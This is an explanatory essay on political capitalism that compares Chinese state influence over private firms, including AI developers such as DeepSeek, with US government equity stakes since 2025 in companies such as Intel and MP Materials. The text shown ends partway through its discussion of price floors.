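# Political capitalism in the United States and China: government stakes in AI firms and the rule of law

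## What is political capitalism?

Political capitalism is an economy of mostly private firms whose profits depend heavily on political power and on officials' discretion, meaning their freedom to favour or burden a particular firm when no rule settles the case. The term is about a century old and for most of that time had little to do with China, but it has become topical because of a debate about the United States. Since 2025 the American government has taken shares in dozens of companies, including the chipmaker Intel, and has charged some firms for permission to export. In 2026 it began to discuss owning part of the leading AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many economists and lawyers now make the convergence claim, which is that American capitalism is coming to resemble China's in how the state and firms deal with each other. Others reply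 that the likeness is superficial, or that the change is justified.

The writers who shaped the term "political capitalism" meant quite different things by it, so whether the claim holds depends a good deal on the definition.

### Weber, Kolko and Holcombe

The German sociologist Max Weber used "political capitalism" in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, to mean making money through political power instead of through trade in a free market. One of his examples was the tax farmer, a private person who pays a ruler for the right to collect taxes and keeps whatever he collects above that sum. The tax farmer is a kind of capitalist because he risks capital for profit, but his income depends on the ruler's grant. Weber's other examples included war, piracy, large-scale usury and colonisation, and Unpopular Front's *Notes on ‘Political Capitalism’*, a short history of the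 term, quotes him tracing the practice back to Hammurabi. He thought it hindered modern capitalism. Where a ruler and his staff control the best opportunities for profit, people spend money on winning their favour and invest less in factories.

Weber saw political capitalism in the modern West as well as in the ancient world. The economist Branko Milanovic (2019), in *Capitalism, Alone*, quotes a passage from *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* in which Weber finds the same character in modern Western promoters, concession hunters and war profiteers.

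Weber had seen political capitalism as an irrational leftover, but Gabriel Kolko, an American historian of the New Left, argued in the 1960s that modern firms used it to put their markets in order. Kolko studied the Progressive Era, the decades around 1900 when Washington began to regulate big business in earnest, and argued that big business had wanted much of the regulation because competition was hurting it. He used the term to mean using politics to make markets stable and predictable, and to protect firms from the attacks that voters in a democracy might otherwise launch.

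Kolko was a socialist, but his thesis had admirers with very different politics, notably the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. Free-market critics Bradley and Donway call it bad theory and bad history in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*. Whoever is right about the Progressive Era, a firm can profit from a rule that applies to everyone if the rule hurts its rivals more. For example, a large meatpacker can absorb inspection costs that would put a small one out of business.

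Randall Holcombe, an economist who applies economic reasoning to politics, used Kolko's concept to name a whole economic system. In *Political Capitalism as a Distinct Economic System*, Holcombe (2015) defines it as one in which "the economic and political elite cooperate for their mutual benefit", largely by designing rules that keep both groups in their positions. In *Political Capitalism*, which is about the United States, Holcombe (2018) argues that this system is neither a mixed economy nor a midpoint between capitalism and socialism. In *Randall G. Holcombe*, a review of the book, Cutsinger (2019) writes that Holcombe aims to convince readers that a new economic system has emerged in countries like the United States.

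It is unclear whether political capitalism is new. According to the review by AIER, a free-market research institute, Holcombe quotes David Stockman from the right and Joseph Stiglitz from the left to show that both think elites run the system for themselves. Their agreement shows that the complaint is widespread, but it is little evidence of when the problem began. A Marxist version of the idea has the same weakness. Dylan Riley and Robert Brenner argued in *New Left Review* in 2022 that in the United States raw political power, more than productive investment, now determines the rate of return. They cited tax breaks, cheap sales of public assets, very low interest rates and a run of large spending laws from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. A definition that includes low interest rates will fit almost any modern state. Tim Barker replied, in a passage quoted by Unpopular Front, that every item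 on the list already existed at some point between 1945 and 1973, the supposed golden age of productive capitalism.

### Milanovic and China

By the 2000s, the term "political capitalism" had been revived in writing about Eastern Europe. Ganev (2009) observes in *Postcommunist Political Capitalism* that scholars used it for economies that had left central planning without becoming what they considered normal capitalism. Milanovic then used it to describe China.

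The argument of *Capitalism, Alone* is that capitalism no longer has a rival but comes in two kinds. The United States is the leading case of what Milanovic calls "liberal meritocratic" capitalism, and China of political capitalism. China counts as capitalist on his reckoning because private owners hold most of the capital, most workers earn wages and firms make their own decisions about production and prices. He puts the state's share of Chinese output at no more than about 20 percent. What makes the system political is a set of three features:

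1. *An efficient bureaucracy.* Technocrats run the state, and they need to win their posts on merit, because their main duty is to deliver economic growth and growth is what justifies their rule.
2. *The absence of a binding rule of law.* The state has laws and in most cases applies them. But the elite can decline to apply them to itself and its supporters, or can apply them with full force (and a little extra) to a political opponent or a business competitor.
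3. *An autonomous state.* The state can pursue what it takes to be the national interest and can rein in private capital when it wants to. Capitalists may grow rich, but they may not dictate policy.

The state's autonomy depends on the absence of binding law, because a government cannot be free to move against any firm at any time if a court can stop it. The bureaucracy is harder to reconcile with this arrangement, since its members are trained to follow rules but must bend them for some people and not for others. Their discretion is also worth money, so officials sell it, which is why Milanovic treats corruption as part of the system's design. But too much corruption slows growth and makes inequality glaring, and the elite's claim to rule depends on preventing both.

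He interprets recent Chinese politics as a search for a tolerable balance between the rule of law and official discretion. Hu Jintao, president from 2003 to 2013, leaned towards more law-abiding administration, while Xi Jinping has punished the worst abuses of discretion without removing officials' discretion.

Milanovic differs most sharply from Holcombe in treating the state as autonomous. In Holcombe's account of the United States, the political and economic elites work together, whereas in Milanovic's account of China, the political elite confines the economic elite. Chen Yun, a senior Communist planner, compared this arrangement to keeping a bird in a cage, because the bird suffocates if the cage is too tight and flies away if there is no cage. Scambler's *Milanovic on the Chinese Elite* (2026), a set of notes on Milanovic's later book *The Great Global Transformation*, quotes him as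 writing that under political capitalism the state must not let capitalist interests "co-opt" it. Milanovic did the most to attach the term "political capitalism" to China, but according to the same notes he uses a different term, "national market liberalism", for the United States in the era that Donald Trump typifies. He uses this term for a mix of tariffs, sanctions and state-led industrial policy with low taxes on capital and deregulation.

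Milanovic (2019) warned that liberal capitalist countries such as the United States risk moving "not toward socialism but toward a convergence with political capitalism" if they fail to deal with inequality. In the route he describes, the rich create a plutocracy by using their wealth to take control of politics through campaign money, think tanks and media, whereas in China political control is the way to wealth. Both routes lead to a durable elite that holds both wealth and political power. The evidence would differ, though, because officials would give orders to owners in the Chinese case and owners would give orders to officials in a plutocracy. A deal between a president and a chief executive does not by itself show which is happening.

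The convergence claim therefore means something different under each author's definition. By Weber's, every modern economy has political capitalism to some degree. By Kolko's, the United States has had it since around 1900, so nothing in 2025 could have introduced it. Holcombe's system was in place by 2018 at the latest, which would make the recent deals a continuation of it. Only Milanovic's version has a threshold that the country might now be crossing. Courts would have to lose their power to constrain officials, and the state would have to control business rather than be controlled by it, competently enough to keep growth high. (His list of eleven political-capitalist countries is stricter still, since it includes only states where one party has held power for decades.) An America with weakened courts and a government controlled by a few rich owners would easily meet Holcombe's definition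 but not Milanovic's, because the state would lack autonomy from business.

### One firm, four favours

People in this debate often use the related terms "state capitalism", "industrial policy" and "cronyism" in place of "political capitalism". The differences are easier to see with the example of Tarn, an invented company that makes cooling equipment for data centres and wants to build a factory.

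The legislature offers a tax credit worth a quarter of the cost of any new factory that meets published conditions. Tarn and its main rival both meet the conditions and claim the credit, without any official having to pick Tarn. This is industrial policy, a government's attempt to steer investment towards chosen industries.

Now suppose that a minister offers Tarn $200 million to build in a particular district, on terms the two of them negotiate. The rival gets nothing. The aim may be the same as before, so this is still industrial policy, but Tarn's profit now depends on the negotiation. An economy would be politically capitalist if most large firms earned their profits this way, but one such deal is not enough. In *State Capitalism in America*, written nine months into Trump's second term, Ely Sandler describes a similar break with earlier American practice. According to Sandler, the Biden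 administration used tax credits, competitive grants and widely available loan guarantees to change incentives across a sector, while the Trump administration directs the investment decisions of individual firms.

In a third version, the state buys a tenth of Tarn. This purchase belongs to state capitalism, in which the state itself owns, finances or directs firms that operate in markets. Alami, in *State Capitalist Mutations Under Trump 2.0*, calls the notion ambiguous and contested. It overlaps with political capitalism, but either can exist without the other. Weber's tax farmer was a private businessman who lived entirely off political favour. A public fund that held the same small share of every listed company and never intervened would make the state a large owner without favouring any of them.

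In *Reinventing State Capitalism*, Aldo Musacchio and Sergio Lazzarini distinguish two roles a state can play as an owner. As a majority owner, it controls a firm's management and operations. As a minority investor, it holds a smaller stake and mostly stays passive. Sandler argues that the emerging American pattern fits neither role, because the government holds small stakes but behaves like an activist investor, who buys shares to change what management does. This seems right, because a government that owns a tenth of a company can vote, complain or sell like any other shareholder, but it can also set the tariffs the company faces, grant or refuse its export licences and buy its products.

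Finally, suppose an official cancels a safety inspection at Tarn because the owner is an old friend or a donor. This is cronyism in the everyday sense, a favour done because of a personal tie and with no public purpose. Some writers use the word much more broadly. *Liberalism and Cronyism* (Holcombe and Castillo 2013) sorts all real political and economic systems into those two categories, which makes cronyism nearly a synonym for political capitalism. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a negotiated subsidy or a state shareholding can be honest and still make a firm's fortunes depend on an official.

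### Shares, votes, warrants and golden shares

A share is a part of a company's ownership that carries a claim on its profits and usually one vote in electing its directors. If a company with 90 million shares issues 10 million new ones to the government, the government owns a tenth of the company and every earlier holder owns a smaller fraction than before. A company can also issue shares without votes, and a large block of these gives a government a claim on profits but almost no control. An investor with voting shares can also give up influence by promising to vote as the board recommends. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. With warrants for 5 million shares at $20, the government could pay $100 million for stock worth $250 million if the price reached $50, and it would let the warrants lapse if the price stayed below $20. A golden share is a small or nominal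 holding with special rights, such as a seat on the board or a veto over selling the company or closing a plant. It can give a government a great deal of control even though it brings almost none of the profit.

### Which parts of the rule of law each favour strains

Milanovic's definition depends on the rule of law, which means government by general, public rules that bind officials too and that independent courts enforce. It has several parts, and a country can lose one while keeping others. Rules are *general* when they apply to a class of cases rather than singling anyone out. Firms have *notice* when they can read a rule before they act. *Equal application* means that two firms in the same position are treated the same way. *Courts are independent* when judges can rule against the government without losing their jobs. *Officials are bound by law* when they need legal authority for what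 they do and are held accountable for exceeding it.

Tarn's tax credit is largely consistent with these principles, unless its drafters wrote conditions that only Tarn could meet, which would make the rule general only on paper. Kolko and Holcombe worry about this kind of favour, and courts that apply the law faithfully will not stop it. The negotiated subsidy lacks generality and notice. Tarn's rival cannot look up what it would have to do to receive $200 million. Publishing a call for applications, with criteria, would restore much of the generality and notice.

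State shareholding mainly threatens the equal application of the law. Once the government owns a tenth of Tarn, the officials who inspect Tarn's competitors and rule on Tarn's mergers work for one of its owners. Even if those officials act impeccably, a competitor and its potential investors have reason to doubt it. Sandler points to the position of an upstart chipmaker now that the federal government is backing Intel. Shareholding can also strain the principle that the law binds officials, if no statute gave them the power to buy the shares.

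By cancelling the inspection, the official acted outside the law and directly violated its equal application. Independent courts can do little about it, because someone has to bring a case and the only two people who know about the favour both gain from it.

Officials who can exempt their allies from the law can usually also use it against their opponents. Milanovic gives the example of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian billionaire. His point is that the authorities chose when to apply the law and to whom, and it holds even if Khodorkovsky was guilty. Where officials have this discretion, a firm has to worry about its standing with the government even if it has never asked for a favor.

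## How does the Chinese state own and steer private firms?

Chinese officials have this kind of discretion over nearly every large private firm in the country. Some of it comes from state ownership, and much of the rest comes from powers that officials have even where the state owns no shares, such as granting licences, directing bank credit and deciding whom to investigate.

### Shares, party cells, licences and credit

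The oldest form of state ownership is the state-owned enterprise, a company that a central, provincial or city government owns or controls. These companies affect private ones partly because Beijing has reserved whole industries for state firms. In the late 1990s, the central government restricted nine "strategic and pillar" industries to a handful of state firms (Bai, Hsieh and Song, 2019, *Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics*). In aluminium, it gave one of its own companies, Chinalco, the exclusive right to buy the country's bauxite ore, and no other company could legally make the metal. Chinalco had 98 percent of the market in the early 2000s.

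Governments also buy minority stakes in private firms, often through guidance funds. A guidance fund invests public money, usually alongside private money, in industries that officials want to grow. The best known are the national semiconductor funds. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that critics point to the corruption and waste that plagued them. State bodies have also put billions of dollars into private firms such as the ride-hailing company Didi and the payments company Ant Group, according to The Edge Singapore.

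A Chinese golden share, or "special management share", is typically a stake of about 1 percent in a subsidiary. The practice began in the media. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups that took such shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The state later took a stake and a board seat in the Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Oster and Osawa of The Information described this as part of a wider effort to oversee social media and news. In January 2023 a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. People who spoke to The Irish Times said the purpose was to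 tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser.

A similar 1 percent stake in a Tencent subsidiary cost 600,000 yuan, less than $100,000, according to The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit*. At that price, the state is unlikely to have bought the stake for the dividends. Outsiders mostly do not know which rights the state obtained, and it may seldom need to use them.

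The Communist Party also operates inside firms through party cells. Its constitution calls for a cell in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the cell to operate. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Cells in private firms have no such formal power, and many do little beyond study sessions and recruitment, but a firm in trouble can offer to give its cell a more serious role. When regulators shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app in April 2018, founder Zhang Yiming published an apology promising stronger "party building" and thousands more content reviewers. Some political scientists think the party's role has grown enough to need a new name. In *Party-State Capitalism* (Kardon and Rithmire 2025), a recorded conversation, Meg Rithmire says she and two co-authors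 coined the title phrase after noticing a profound shift in how the party-state intervenes in the economy.

Licences can bring the state in as a partner. The first company licensed to run a personal credit agency was Baihang Credit, which Bai, Hsieh and colleagues describe in *Special Deals from Special Investors* as a joint venture of the central bank, Ant and Tencent. Access to loans matters to many more firms than these licences do. State banks often ration loans to private companies and charge them higher interest, according to research cited in *State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021). Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* reports that more than 98 percent of companies listed on mainland exchanges received subsidies in 2020, so receiving one tells us little about a firm's connections. A favoured firm would stand out by the size and terms of its subsidy, but local governments hand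 out much of the money and China does not share the details.

### Joint ventures with the state

A private owner can also be tied to the state by owning a company together with it. *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) measures how common this is using the national business registry, where every Chinese firm has to list its immediate owners. Often these owners are shell companies that belong to other shell companies. Chinese shells have to register too, so each chain can be traced up to a person, a state body, a foreign owner or some other private organisation.

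They then looked for firms in which a private owner and a state owner each held at least 10 percent, and called such private owners "directly connected" to the state. An owner is "indirectly connected" if their only tie to the state runs through another private owner. For example, in 2019 the family behind East Hope, a conglomerate that started in animal feed, had stakes of at least 10 percent in 236 companies and owned 210 of them outright. Fourteen of the others were joint ventures with state owners, which makes the family directly connected. The remaining twelve were joint ventures with nine smaller private owners. Six of those nine had no tie to the state except through East Hope, which makes them indirectly connected.

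Larger private owners are more likely to have ties to the state. The table ranks private owners in 2019 by registered capital, the money they commit to their firms, as a rough measure of size.

| Private owners by size | Directly connected | Indirectly connected | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 100 | 65% | 13% | 78% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 63% | 14% | 78% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44% | 27% | 70% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 17% | 40% | 58% |
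| All smaller owners | 0.2% | 5% | 6% |

Most accounts of China's growth say that the private sector displaced the state sector. It did, but between 2000 and 2019 nearly all of the private sector's gain went to connected owners, meaning those in business with the state or with somebody who was. Their share of all registered capital in China rose from about 14 percent to 33.5 percent, while the share held by unconnected private owners rose only from about 41 percent to 43 percent.

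Some of these ties are very weak. The number of directly connected owners almost tripled between 2000 and 2019, while the number of indirectly connected owners grew fifty-fold, to 3.5 million. More than 1.5 million owners were over five steps away from the state in 2019, and few officials are likely to know or care who they are. The direct ties, which covered 15 percent of registered capital, are a better measure of political connection. The figures for 2000 and 2010 are partly reconstructed, and rest on the assumption that firms still active in 2013 had always had the same owners as in that year.

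A state partner can help a private owner enter a restricted market. East Hope's aluminium business began as a joint venture with a firm owned by the city of Sanmenxia, and the partnership got it into a market that the central government had reserved for Chinalco. Others probably did the same, since private owners with state ties are more common in industries where the state has a large presence. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), an article based on the same research, estimates from a model that the spread of such ties may have raised private output by 4.2 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

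The less friendly interpretation is that the state was pushing its way into private firms to control them. The paper casts doubt on this, mainly because state owners hold only a small share of their private partners' businesses, and because the share of capital that the state controls fell even faster than the share it owns. I would put limited weight on the small size of the stakes, since a golden share gives the state a say in a firm with only 1 percent ownership.

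 The data also stop in 2019, a year before Beijing turned on its largest internet companies.

### Special deals from rival cities

A state partner can help a private firm get round bad formal rules. Bai and colleagues (2019) argue that Chinese private firms grew despite such rules because local officials gave chosen firms this help. In 2013 they visited a southern city with seven vice-mayors, each of whom looked after about 30 private firms. The vice-mayor for education and civil affairs proudly gave them a flow chart of his main job, which was to find promising businesses and arrange deals for them. They estimate that about 200 firms in the city had such a deal, which might include cheap land, better roads, an exemption from a regulation, lobbying in Beijing or a promise to keep competitors out.

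Officials had reasons to help private firms. Some wanted promotion, and others wanted school fees for a child or a hidden stake in the firm. East Hope's owner said, "local officials, even corrupt ones, need to have political achievements." Sanmenxia sold East Hope bauxite that Chinalco had the legal right to buy. Chinalco fought the deal, but the city had enough political influence to preserve it. Other private firms in the province followed, and by 2008 Chinalco had lost about half of the market.

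A deal that blocks competitors ought to be bad for growth, and the authors agree that many are. They think rivalry between cities limited the damage. Shanghai could protect its joint venture with General Motors at home, but it could not stop the small city of Wuhu from backing a carmaker of its own, Chery. Wuhu's vice-mayor obtained a licence to make engines, then one to make cars for sale only in Wuhu, and finally, after a political patron in Beijing pressed Shanghai's state carmaker to take 20 percent of Chery, a licence to sell nationwide. One of Chery's first models was a copy of a small GM car, and it reached the market six months before GM's own version. (GM presumably took a dimmer view of this arrangement than the economists do.)

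It is hard to say how much of China's growth came from special deals. Many of them exempted a firm from a rule that should not have existed, and repealing the rule would have helped every firm, not just the well-connected ones. The economist Yasheng Huang, whose work the authors build on, thinks the deals harmed growth. The deals also depend on officials benefiting from them, which is why the authors expected Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign to slow the economy.

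Rivalry between cities also doesn't protect a firm that the central government opposes. Dai Guofang built a large steel company in Changzhou by splitting it into 22 smaller ones, each small enough to be legal for a private steelmaker. Bai and colleagues relay an account that he spent five years in jail without trial or charges, allegedly for competing with a state firm.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

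The best-known case of this kind began on 24 October 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. Ma controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged consumer loans on a huge scale. Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the largest stock market listing ever planned.

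On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the meeting and the changed regulatory environment. In December the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries another 7.1 billion yuan that July.

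The regulators had legitimate grounds to act. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books, so banks bore most of the risk, and exclusivity demands like Alibaba's would interest antitrust authorities in many countries. But the same authorities had tolerated both practices for years and had already approved the listing, and they changed their minds within ten days of Jack Ma's speech. Even if every charge was fair, other founders could reasonably conclude that the regulators acted because of the speech.

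Alibaba formally had the right to ask for a review of the fine and then sue, but it accepted the penalty and promised to comply. A lawsuit would have meant asking a court under party leadership to overrule a central agency, while other agencies went on deciding what Alibaba and Ant could do next. Ant's state investors did not prevent any of this. In *Agility Over Stability*, written during the campaign, Zhang (2021) warned that such a volatile policy swing itself created risks for investors and social welfare.

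### State money in AI developers

The state has been gentler with the companies that train AI models, and has lately been investing in them. Its main central-government fund for this is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) from the third national semiconductor fund. Zhang writes in The Wire China that the new fund also aims for self-sufficiency and is meant to invest across the industry, from chip design to applications.

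The fund invested in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models made it famous in early 2025. DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in the summer of 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it from founder Liang Wenfeng. The fund's stake was 0.28 percent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), a Securities Times report based on the company's registration. It paid about 980 million yuan. Despite its small stake, the fund got better terms than any other investor. It bought its shares directly, while the others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

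State investors played a much larger part in the second round, which DeepSeek registered in November 2026. The round raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. State money made up about 27 percent, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to a summary of The Information's reporting on the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, 2026). The AI fund invested another billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each invested between 2 and 8 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts (刘, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, 2026).

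If these figures are right, state investors now own roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek but have voting rights on well under 1 percent. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that investors in the second-round partnership, including state investors, have no votes. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek screened its investors and mostly refused to negotiate terms, and that one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

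So Liang has kept control of DeepSeek, to the extent that shares can give him control. The company is also reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai, which will require approvals like those Ant believed it had secured.

City governments have also invested in AI developers, much as the special-deals account would predict. In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company, raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. The state's golden shares also give it a foothold in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all train leading models, although it took those shares to supervise media content.

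### Platform state capitalism

Zhang and S. Alex Yang of the London Business School explain how these parts work together with a theory they call "platform state capitalism". They compare the Chinese government to a company that runs a digital platform, such as an app store. The operator attracts outside developers, who make most of the apps. It sets the rules for how they deal with each other and with customers, and makes it hard to leave.

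The state starts by subsidising entry. On Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Zhang and Yang describe a repeated pattern in which too many firms enter, compete ruinously and then consolidate. They see it in electric cars and now among more than 140 makers of humanoid robots. Officials therefore do not need to know in advance which firm is best. The state then regulates dealings among the firms that have joined. Finally, it restricts exit, for example through export controls, to keep what the system has built inside it. In August 2020, when Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a veto over the sale.

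On this theory, the AI fund bought into DeepSeek to coordinate it with the rest of the Chinese supply chain, not simply to back a national champion. If DeepSeek's widely used models run well on Chinese chips, more developers will want those chips. DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's processors.

The coordination is real, but it is doubtful that the shares produce it. The fund cannot outvote Liang with a fraction of a percent, and DeepSeek was working with Huawei before the fund invested. American export controls give any Chinese developer a strong reason to do so anyway. The other state investors may have had more ordinary motives, since this was the most sought-after deal in the country and many private investors could not get in. The theory also makes the state sound more unified than it is, when Wuhu and Shanghai spent years fighting over who could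 sell cars. (*State Platform Capitalism*, a 2025 book by Rolf and Schindler (2025), has a confusingly similar title but is about both the United States and China.)

Officials can steer AI developers without owning any of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists tools such as cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. It argues that with these tools Beijing has little reason to seize a leading developer, and good reason not to, because the best researchers might leave.

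### What protects a private firm

China's constitution has protected lawful private property since 2004, and firms have been able to sue government agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law since 1990. Plaintiffs sometimes win, usually against local agencies in disputes with little political weight. Bai and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote in 2019 that China had no clear formal legal protection for private property. Their other claim, that China had no independent judiciary to enforce contracts, identifies the more serious problem, because the Communist Party leads the courts and does not accept that they should be independent of it. Judicial independence is the constraint missing from political capitalism as Milanovic defines it.

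The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, is China's first general law on the private sector. It promises private firms equal treatment and equal access to markets outside a published list of restricted industries. It bars officials from imposing arbitrary fines, seizing property beyond what the law allows, or breaking a contract because the person who signed it has left office. It also addresses raids by police from one region on companies in another to raise money for their own budgets.

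These rules are sensible, and Beijing's decision to write them down suggests that officials had often done what they forbid. But the law also places the promotion of private business under party leadership, and when officials break it, the main remedy is for a higher authority to order a correction and discipline those responsible. That could help a company facing a greedy county government, if someone higher up wants to intervene. It would not have helped Ant in November 2020, because Ant's problem was with the central government and it had no higher authority to complain to.

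## What has the United States government taken from companies since 2025?

At the start of 2025, the United States government owned very little of corporate America. Its main holdings were in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies it had rescued in 2008. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, Hillman's running count published by the Council on Foreign Relations, lists 48 deals for stakes in companies, worth $30.3 billion, that the government had announced by early November 2026. The Commerce Department made 29 of them, the Defense Department 13, the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank) six and the Energy Department two. These figures add up to 50, presumably because agencies worked together on a couple of the deals.

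Nine of the first sixteen American deals were in critical minerals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, in April and October 2025. The rest of the portfolio includes steel, chips, quantum computing, nuclear power and rocket motors. Most of the newer deals are small. The Council on Foreign Relations tracker showed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in July 2026, and the next 18 added only $3.6 billion. Intel alone accounts for $8.9 billion of the total.

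Counts of the government's stakes differ, and Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that no agency publishes an official list. CBS News reported 41 in December in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, a month after Hillman's 48. Some of the gap may come from counting companies instead of deals, since one company can sign several. The totals also depend on what counts as a stake. Hillman includes "quasi-equity", which means arrangements that work like ownership but are not shares yet, such as a cut of the profits or a warrant.

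Hillman also counts deals when the government announces them, as does the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*. Many of the 2026 deals are only letters of intent, in which the Commerce Department and a company set out the terms they expect to agree on. The department announced letters with nine companies in May, for about $2 billion, and with seven in July, for $874 million. Some of these may never turn into shares, so the government probably owns part of fewer companies than it has announced deals with.

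The government has taken more than shares. Sandler sorts its dealings with individual firms into three roles. As an investor, it buys into a company; as a broker, it pushes private companies into deals with each other; and as a rentier, it charges for access or permission.

### The Intel stake

On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.87 billion. The price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. The government had already awarded Intel all of this money. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel issued about 275 million of the shares at once and put the other 159 million in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money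 arrived.

Intel had been due to get $8.9 billion for building factories and supplying the military. Under the deal, it got the same money for doing those things and giving the government a tenth of the company. Intel had already received another $2.2 billion in grants, and the government gave up its rights under those grants to claw money back or share in Intel's profits in some circumstances.

The government has few formal powers as an Intel shareholder. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but it can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51 percent.

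The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories. Intel's shares closed at $56.28 on 6 November 2026. At that price, the government could use the warrant to buy each share for about $36 less than it was worth, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's board would have to count that loss as a cost of selling the foundry.

It is doubtful that Intel had much choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes papers prepared for Intel's board, which became public through a shareholder lawsuit. According to these, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also mention advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. (In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick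 said Intel was "excited to welcome the United States of America as a shareholder".)

The government was holding $5.7 billion that Intel was counting on, and two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* reports that the economist Greg Mankiw compared such tactics to a Mafia shakedown. The full notes of the board's meetings are still sealed at Intel's request, and they might show that the company was under less pressure than these facts suggest.

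### Intel's share price

The government's Intel investment has made money, at least on paper. Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that the 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The gain was therefore about $52 billion at the June record and about $15.5 billion by November. Trump overstated it on 2 July when he said, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." Even the November gain is an excellent return, and a plain grant would have given taxpayers no shares.

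But Intel's share price is a poor measure of the policy's success, because the purpose was to get advanced chips made in the United States. Some of the rise also had nothing to do with the government. Two other chip companies, Arm and Marvell, hit records in June and then fell by 60 and 55 percent respectively, much as Intel did, because investors were changing their minds about the AI boom.

Intel's market value rose faster than that of other chip companies. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute, where he works, that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August had it only kept pace with them. He attributes part of the difference to Tan's turnaround plan and "a good chunk" to politics. We cannot tell from the share price alone how much each contributed.

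Any part of the rise in Intel's share price that comes from investors expecting officials to send it customers would be a bad sign. The shares can go up this way without Intel's factories getting any better. The foundry was still losing a lot of money in August, although sales of Intel's data-centre products have grown quickly since. The rise would be better evidence for the policy if it had come from outside customers freely choosing Intel's factories.

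The government also cannot easily collect the gain. If it started selling, other investors might conclude that Intel had lost the government's protection, and sell too. Intel is the only investment that has gained much so far. Lincicome writes that the others had returned little by August, and that several were trading below the price the government had paid.

### Price floors, vetoes and start-ups

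In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and makes magnets. The shares are arguably the least important part of the deal. The department also promised to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years and guaranteed a minimum price for the rare earths used in them, which Washington Examiner's *List* identifies as neodymium-praseodymium metal and oxide.

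Unlike buying shares, the price floor protects the mine from a well-funded competitor that could otherwise bankrupt it by selling cheaply for a few years. Suppose the floor is $100 a kilogram, and Chinese producers push the market price down to $60. The government pays the other $40, so the mine stays open and a bank can safely lend against its income. The government recovers a little of what it spends through its shares in the company and a profit-sharing arrangement.

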